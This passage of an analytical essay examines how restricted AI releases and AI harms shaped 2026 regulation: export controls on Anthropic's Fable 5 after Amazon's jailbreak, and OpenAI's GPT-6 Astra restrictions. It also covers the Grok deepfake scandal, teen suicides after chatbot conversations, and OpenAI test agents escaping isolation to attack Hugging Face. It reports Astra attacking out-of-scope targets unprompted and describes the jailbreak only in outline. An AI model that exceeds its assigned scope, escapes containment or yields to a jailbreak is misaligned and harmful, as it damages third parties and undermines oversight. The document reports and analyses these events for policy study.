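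GPT-5.5's progress supports Anthropic's warning that other developers would soon have similar abilities. It also means restricting Mythos could give defenders only a short head start. Both points support the case for a law, because one company's caution does little if its competitors are a few months behind.

Claims about hacking also made a better public case than claims about biology because testers could check them quickly and safely. They could let the model attack a simulated network and count the steps it completed. Software maintainers could check whether a reported flaw was real. A biological trial takes far longer, and no responsible researcher would make a weapon to complete one.

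### Was it marketing?

Anthropic had commercial reasons to publicise Mythos. In the announcement, it also said that the model had the highest scores of any model so far on a range of coding tasks, and that it eventually wanted customers to use similar models at scale. A product that is supposedly too powerful to sell makes a company's other products sound impressive. If Anthropic was also short of computing power, it may have given up little by serving only a few dozen organisations.

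The AI Security Institute's results make it hard to believe that the danger was invented, but they are weak evidence of the motive for the restriction. A company can have a dangerous model, want publicity and lack chips at the same time. The length of the restriction is slightly better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also limited Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to small groups of vetted organisations. That would be a long time to keep up a publicity stunt, because the attention fades while the lost sales continue. A continuing chip shortage could still explain the restrictions, and Anthropic hasn't published enough about its computing capacity for outsiders to rule this out.

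Karnofsky's worry about crying wolf applies here too, but less strongly. Some readers probably remembered GPT-2 and dismissed the announcement, but unlike in 2019, they could look at the results of a government test.

### From the announcement to the executive order

The influence on Congress is the best documented, because Trahan credited the Mythos announcement with motivating her work on the FRONTIER Act. But she didn't say whether the restriction itself influenced her, or whether she would have reacted the same way to a model anyone could buy.

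The evidence from the White House begins in early May. According to reports described by the National Law Review, previews of Mythos had raised concerns, and the administration was considering requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, publicly compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Meanwhile, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was signing voluntary testing agreements with developers. A clearance rule would have been a striking change for an administration that had spent the previous winter trying to stop states from regulating AI.

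The rule never appeared. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. The White House also cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, says that Trump rejected the draft hours before the ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

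Sacks probably wasn't responsible for making the review voluntary, though. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to a leaked draft that Politico published on 22 May. If this was the draft that Trump had rejected, the administration had already given up on compulsory clearance by then, and the late objections mainly shortened the review.

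Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register mentions neither Anthropic nor Mythos and says only that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee warns more specifically that AI can find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits with little human input. Anthropic had claimed nearly the same thing in April, but by June officials could have learned it from several places. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the order was "seemingly in reaction" to the hacking risks of frontier models, which is a lawyer's inference. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* mentions months of debate inside the administration, some of which may have come before Mythos.

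The order's resemblance to Project Glasswing suggests that officials borrowed from it. Under the voluntary scheme, the government and the developer together choose "trusted partners" who receive a model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos eight weeks earlier. The order also creates a clearinghouse, run with AI companies and infrastructure operators, to check software flaws and coordinate repairs. But security researchers have long reported flaws privately before publishing them, so officials may have started from that practice rather than from Glasswing.

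If the restriction did influence the order, it probably mainly affected what the order targets. The government's tests cover only "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The order includes no tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had restricted its models over that risk a year earlier but couldn't prove the danger.

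People disagreed widely about how strict the order was. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, criticised the order for what it still allowed companies to release.

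Both descriptions are fair. Mythos gave officials a reason to worry about frontier models and an example of a company that had handled the problem without a law. An administration that accepted both points and didn't want to regulate would probably choose something like a voluntary review.

### What became of the review framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. A White House official said they finished on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration would discuss the scheme with companies the following Tuesday, but the official gave no details of its contents.

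OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the White House framework, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of Axios's reporting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details of the finished version by the day of the meeting. The White House planned to share its criteria for which models the framework covers, and its methods for testing them, only with developers and researchers who needed this information. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September.

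Secrecy makes sense for some of this material, since a detailed hacking test could help hackers, or help a developer train a model to pass it. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing what a review involves. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that accountability usually requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to check whether companies keep their promises. A private exchange between a developer and the government might make a model safer, but it gives the public and Congress little evidence of danger.

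Government review had begun before the framework existed. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each got an informal go-ahead from the government before releasing their latest models widely, after negotiations with several agencies that sometimes disagreed. The White House insisted it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. But after the export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, developers had good reason to keep officials happy. Some of the pressure behind the "voluntary" reviews therefore came from the export controls rather than from the restrictions on Mythos.

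The government may also struggle to check companies' warnings. Axios cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI plan gives it. CAISI's budget is $15 million. Officials therefore have to rely more on what companies tell them, which makes it easier for a company to exaggerate a danger or play it down.

### Who gets access

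Restricting a model also determines who benefits from it. Several of the companies that received Mythos first were already among the largest in the world, and they could repair their products while smaller competitors waited. Critics argue that the government's review framework also favors large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies that know the rules can plan releases around them without having to guess, as small companies do, whether the rules apply.

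Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This concern about regulatory capture can weaken a restriction's value as evidence of danger, because an official who expects a company to profit from a warning will discount it, however much the company appears to give up.

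Access to Mythos has become less concentrated. Open-source maintainers could apply from the start, and Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. The June order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. But as more people use a restricted model, the restriction costs the company less and looks more like an ordinary sales policy.

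### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI provided a second test in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety framework. OpenAI would allow only a small group of testers to use the model's full hacking abilities. Two days later, it began releasing Astra more widely, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

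OpenAI gave up less revenue with this restriction than Anthropic did with its own, because OpenAI could still sell the rest of the model. The restriction also depends on the safeguards working, since customers are using a model that has the dangerous abilities. But a company that puts its own product in its highest danger category invites questions about why it is releasing the product at all.

Outside confirmation followed on 28 September. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

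The next day, Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord. Crowell & Moring describe it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what the president called "self-policing". So a restriction and a worrying government test came just before a lighter federal approach, whereas the Mythos restriction came before a somewhat heavier one. Neither sequence shows what the restriction caused. The White House had probably been preparing the accord before the Institute published its results, and officials had much else to consider besides Astra. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Baker Botts links recent pressure from some federal agencies to breaches of this kind.

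By late September, officials had actual break-ins to consider as well as company warnings and government tests, but the White House still chose a voluntary agreement. It probably opposed binding rules mainly for reasons other than doubt about the danger. If so, another costly restriction would do little to change its mind.

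## When a safeguard is bypassed: the export controls on Claude Fable 5

The White House had shown in June that it was willing to compel AI companies. Ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Officials acted after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

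### Why the safeguards mattered to officials

When a company withholds a model because it is dangerous, officials only have to decide whether they believe the warning. If the company then sells the model and says that safeguards make it safe, officials also have to judge whether the safeguards work.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April and launched Fable 5 within nine weeks, on 9 June. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called Fable 5 a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Anthropic also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners. An official who believed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos would therefore conclude that if Fable's safeguards failed completely, anyone could use Mythos to attack software.

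Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by advertising the danger. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said the company had written the legal case for controls itself "and called it a brand".

But a jailbreak rarely defeats every safeguard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets past this margin but still produces nothing dangerous. A more serious one unlocks a specific harmful ability, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a range of them. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks, because no developer seems able to prevent all of them. The dispute in June was mostly about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

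### From launch to withdrawal and back

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Herrera and Nolan report that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, but added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

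The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. The restriction applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

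Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

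### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

According to Tom's Hardware, the White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said officials then issued the controls "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously. Digital Today, citing Politico, says that officials waited about an hour and a quarter for Amodei to take their first call, and that three more calls followed.

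Anthropic's side described a much more abrupt process. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned launch and nobody had objected. Another Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

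Both sides agree that Anthropic argued instead of withdrawing the models, but it is less clear that the company refused to fix the problem. It later trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique, but could hardly have done so within the 90-minute deadline. Withdrawing the models was the only realistic way to meet it. The deadline also seems to have been flexible, since the letter arrived almost three hours after it passed.

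The evidence on how serious the bypass was mostly favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. However, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws in its 12 June statement, and did not describe the exploit code until its longer account on 30 June.

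A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which quoted Politico. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, because the NSA could have confirmed that the technique worked without concluding that it gave attackers anything they couldn't get from another model.

The jailbreak may not have been the main reason for the controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this with the company. Herrera and Nolan describe a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications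 company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's launch. If so, stronger safeguards might only have delayed the controls.

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, although Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the controls.

### A strict order with no published standard

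Reformers had spent years trying to give a government the power to stop the release of a dangerous model, most notably through California's vetoed SB 1047. The Commerce Department used its existing powers to stop a release within a day of Jassy's call to Bessent.

The order was strict but didn't target the danger well, because it restricted only foreign nationals, and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check everyone's nationality, it could legally have kept selling Fable to Americans without fixing the safeguard.

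The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick had relied on powers that Congress never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. A court might also have found that it violated the First Amendment, since earlier rulings had treated published computer code as protected speech.

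In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick what evidence the department had used, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested all the models against the same standard. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the controls, and whether it would hold a public rulemaking before applying them more generally.

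Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards the government might have been using. Under the narrower one, it could control a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't. Under the broader one, it could control any model with a sensitive ability, even if the same ability is available elsewhere. Anthropic's defence works only under the narrower standard. Hoefer thinks the broader one deserves more credit than its critics allow, because a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late to contain it. The broader standard is also easier to apply, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do. But it would give them a great deal of discretion, because nearly every frontier model has some ability they could call sensitive.

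Officials didn't clearly choose either standard. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That comparison concerns everything the model could do without safeguards, whereas Anthropic was talking about what Amazon's technique had unlocked, so it only sounds like the narrower standard. Both could be right, since an official might accept that this bypass was minor and still worry that someone would soon find a worse one.

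### Would a severity scale have helped?

When the dispute began, the government and the industry had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak must be to cause alarm. One source familiar with the situation told Axios that having one might have prevented the controls. President Biden's executive order had required companies to share the results of safety tests, including whether users could bypass their safeguards, but Trump scrapped the requirement. Even if he had kept it, officials would have needed to decide which results justified taking a model off the market.

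Anthropic has since started to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily people can find or learn the technique

Suppose each criterion is worth up to three points and the government may act at eight. A narrow jailbreak that is easy to use but unlocks nothing new might score 0, 1, 3 and 2, for a total of 6, so the model would stay online. An official who counts any dangerous ability, even one that weaker models share, might instead give 3 points on the first criterion. That would raise the total to 9, and the official could order the company to withdraw the model.

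The draft scale would settle much of the dispute in Anthropic's favour, because a jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker models can do what it makes possible. The scale might have prevented the controls if officials had accepted that criterion beforehand, but there is little sign that they would have. Anthropic also proposed the scale mainly to guide how developers respond to jailbreaks, and did not suggest a score at which the government could intervene.

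A scale could still have helped in a more modest way. Anthropic and the officials would at least have known which questions to ask that Friday, and could have tested other models before deciding. If Anthropic's results are right, those tests would have quickly shown that the bypass offered attackers little new. They wouldn't have resolved any suspicions about Chinese access.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

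Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers instead of the public. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked the company to stagger the release so that the government could test the models first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
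|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | Export controls with legal penalties | A request |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access at first | Nobody, then approved organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved companies |
| General release | Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal | 9 July, 13 days after the preview began |
| Published standard for release | None | None |

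OpenAI had been briefing officials before they acted against Anthropic, so it had reason to expect some government involvement. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected such severe limits, including government approval of each customer. The Fable episode may have made officials more demanding. They may also have become more worried after seeing what GPT-5.6 could do, since OpenAI said the model had improved most at finding and exploiting software flaws.

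OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic and kept more control over the process. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The article also quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who called the government's approach since Mythos an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Companies can't easily appeal under such a regime, because officials never formally refuse permission.

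CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined GPT-5.6 further, and a source said on 7 July that OpenAI had permission for a wide release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted". That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement about Fable. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, he had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

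### What companies learned

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards with a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also says that CAISI's researchers called both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier blocks more harmless requests too. With a million harmless coding requests a day, each extra percentage point of false alarms would block 10,000 of them. If Anthropic's tests are right, the company made Fable worse at ordinary debugging to block help that people could get from weaker models.

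The episode gives companies less incentive to improve their safeguards than one might expect. Before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem, and its own teams and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Officials still acted three days after launch. A company that can't eliminate jailbreaks needs to know how many, and what kinds, the government will tolerate.

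Companies might instead say less about what their models can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned the order could make AI companies less open with the government. Altman told CNBC that companies need to be confident in their safety claims. But companies don't seem to be playing down the danger in public. When Fable returned, Anthropic still wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and in September OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its own highest danger category for hacking. It would be much harder to see whether companies had become less candid with officials in private.

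The clearest change was that companies put more effort into keeping officials satisfied. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington while CAISI tested GPT-5.6. This cooperation could make models safer if the government's tests are good. But under an informal regime, a company also needs officials to trust it, and that trust may depend on matters that have little to do with its safeguards.

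No general rule seems to have come out of the episode. The conditions on Anthropic were in a letter to that company alone, and the voluntary review framework that followed was still unpublished in September. The closest thing to a rule was an unnamed official's comment to Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. The handling of GPT-5.6 was consistent with that, but a comment to a reporter doesn't bind the next official, and developers can't learn from it how to pass. Hoefer warns that such decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody has publicly debated.

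Abroad, the order mostly strengthened calls for countries to build AI that the US government could not switch off. The British MP Tom Tugendhat criticised his country's approach to regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Five weeks after Obernolte signed the letter to Lutnick, he and Lori Trahan introduced a bill to create such a process, the FRONTIER Act. Its suspension power covers only imminent catastrophic risks. It isn't clear whether the Fable episode influenced that limit, but if Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is accurate, the Commerce Secretary would have struggled to show that it posed such a risk.

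## When safeguards are weak or absent: scandals, accidents and new laws

The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards caused no publicly known harm, and the government responded with an order to one company. In other cases, safeguards were missing or failed in ways that hurt people. Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of real women and children, teenagers killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. If scandals lead to regulation, these three should have led to some. So far they have been followed by an EU-wide ban, a California statute and many bills in Congress.

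### How an event becomes a law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden harm that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book on how the US government chooses what to work on. He described three streams that run mostly independently: the problems competing for officials' attention, the solutions that specialists propose, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A new law becomes possible when someone joins all three during a short window of opportunity. A focusing event supplies only the problem, so somebody must also have a proposal ready, and a politician with enough power must want to push it through.

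Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition so that researchers could test it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists his criteria: the event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get.

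The standard example of an accident leading to a new law is the grounding of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. School shootings, the standard counterexample, get enormous attention but seldom change the law, because on a bitterly contested issue each side promotes its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also note that single events tend not to create an opportunity for policy change by themselves. More often, experience of similar events builds up until one of them does.

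In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft, Birkland (2019) calls his own earlier theory too mechanical. He argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but doesn't create new policies by itself. Supporters of a law try to act while people are still alarmed, and opponents try to delay it until the discussion turns to costs.

Safeguards can prevent the scandals and accidents that lead to new laws. They can also make it harder for a developer to escape blame when a disaster does happen. People responsible for a disaster can avoid much of the blame if they can claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and that claim is harder to make if the developer has published a safety framework naming the danger.

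### Grok and the European ban

On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok, his company's chatbot, had generated of him in a bikini. Users of his social network X then asked Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports estimates that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

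Most of the safeguards seem to have been missing. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle concludes that the guardrails were removed or never built, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. *Elon Musk's X under EU investigation* (Arora, 2026) reports that users could still generate images through the chatbot itself even after X limited image editing in some regions and put some features behind a paywall.

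The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X in late January. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) adds that Britain, Malaysia and Indonesia were also taking action. The Commission was not seeking a new law, however. According to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told MEPs that existing legislation, starting with the Digital Services Act, was already enough to secure some compliance.

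Several members disagreed. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak initiated a ban, which the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky helped design. Lagodinsky told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem, so he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

Lawmakers could also add the ban to an existing bill, which was probably much faster than passing a separate one. On 19 November 2025, six weeks before the scandal, the Commission had proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify the EU's AI Act and postpone parts of it. Michael McNamara, one of the two members steering the omnibus through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw it as an opportunity to fill a gap in the law on deepfakes. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May 2026, Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57,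 and the ban has applied since 2 December.

Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) says the ban covers systems sold to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. The second part makes safeguards a legal duty. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, lists the expected safeguards, which include cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Markéta Gregorová, another member who worked on the law, told Soares that complying would cost most providers very little because they already had measures in place.

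So other companies' restraint probably made the ban easier to pass. Most of the industry already used the safeguards, which made them hard to call unworkable, and the failure of one large company, Grok's developer, to use them showed why voluntary action was not enough. This fits the finding by Malhotra and colleagues that voluntary programmes are most effective at preventing stricter rules when every company takes part.

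The Grok case is unusually good evidence that a missing safeguard can cause a law to pass. The idea of a ban predated the scandal, but the Commission had left it out of the omnibus, and the commissioner responsible was still unconvinced after the scandal. Members of Parliament then added the ban, citing Grok-like tools.

The scandal's effect on AI regulation as a whole is less clear, because the same law postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. One of the law's two lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari, told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The popular ban on one kind of image may even have made it easier to vote for the delay, but members voted on the package as a whole, so the vote doesn't show whether it did.

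Companies that break the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but enforcement has been weak so far. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to monitor compliance, 15 months after the deadline.

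Vergnolle thinks this raises the question of whether Europe needed more law at all. The investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open when she wrote in December, more than ten months after it began. If regulators can't penalise a company over child abuse images, which are plainly illegal, she doubts they will manage it over more contested content. A new ban also lets politicians show that they have responded. DeLeo and colleagues likewise argue that a law passed after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from it.

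### Chatbots and minors

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In January 2025, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion" chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it.

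While the legislature was considering the bill, similar cases accumulated. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The same month, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta called those passages a mistake and removed them.

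Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

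On the same day Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. Newsom said this might amount to banning minors from using such products altogether. He had also chosen the milder law on frontier models, when he vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53. Strong public feeling about teenagers' deaths helped SB 243 pass, but Newsom still vetoed the legislature's strictest proposal. Large companies' chatbots already referred many suicidal users to helplines, so these companies could clearly meet SB 243's main requirement.

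SB 243 fits the theory of focusing events better than a law prompted by one shocking story would. Padilla had a bill ready before the Raine lawsuit and the Meta revelations, which came while he needed votes. A suicide after private conversations with a chatbot is not sudden or visible in the way an oil spill is, and people outside the family may not know what the chatbot wrote. Lawsuits made these deaths public by putting chat records in front of reporters and legislators.

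Federal officials also reacted, but achieved less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they protect children. The next month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. In December Trump ordered his advisers to prepare a federal law overriding state AI rules, but told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state protections for children. The scandals had therefore given state child-safety laws some protection from the wider effort to override state AI rules.

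Opponents of federal preemption cited the deaths to defend state regulation more broadly. A campaigner at Demand Progress, an advocacy group, said that voters were "angry about Big Tech's rogue AI telling teens to commit suicide" and wanted Congress to defend state regulation. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) describes the group's poll, which found that only 8 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans trusted companies to prioritise safety adequately, though an advocacy group's poll warrants some caution. Through such arguments, harm to one group can help protect laws on quite different subjects, including catastrophic risk.

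The companies also responded by restricting their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations that November. A restriction adopted after a scandal could reduce demand for further laws, as in economic models of forestalling. However, a year later, The Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) still ranked children's online safety among the subjects most likely to get a bipartisan federal law.

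### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them isolated, but that safeguard failed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

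The attack meets most of Birkland's criteria, since it was sudden and rare, and it suggested worse harms to come. But it lacked some features that make an event powerful. According to Birkland, news organisations give the most prominent coverage to events with vivid images and sympathetic victims, and the immediate victim here was a technology company.

It would be easy to credit the attack with every AI bill that Congress discussed that autumn. The dates show otherwise.

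| Measure | First made public | Connection to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thune and Klobuchar's Senate bill | November 2023 | Older, but its sponsors were revising it in September 2026 |
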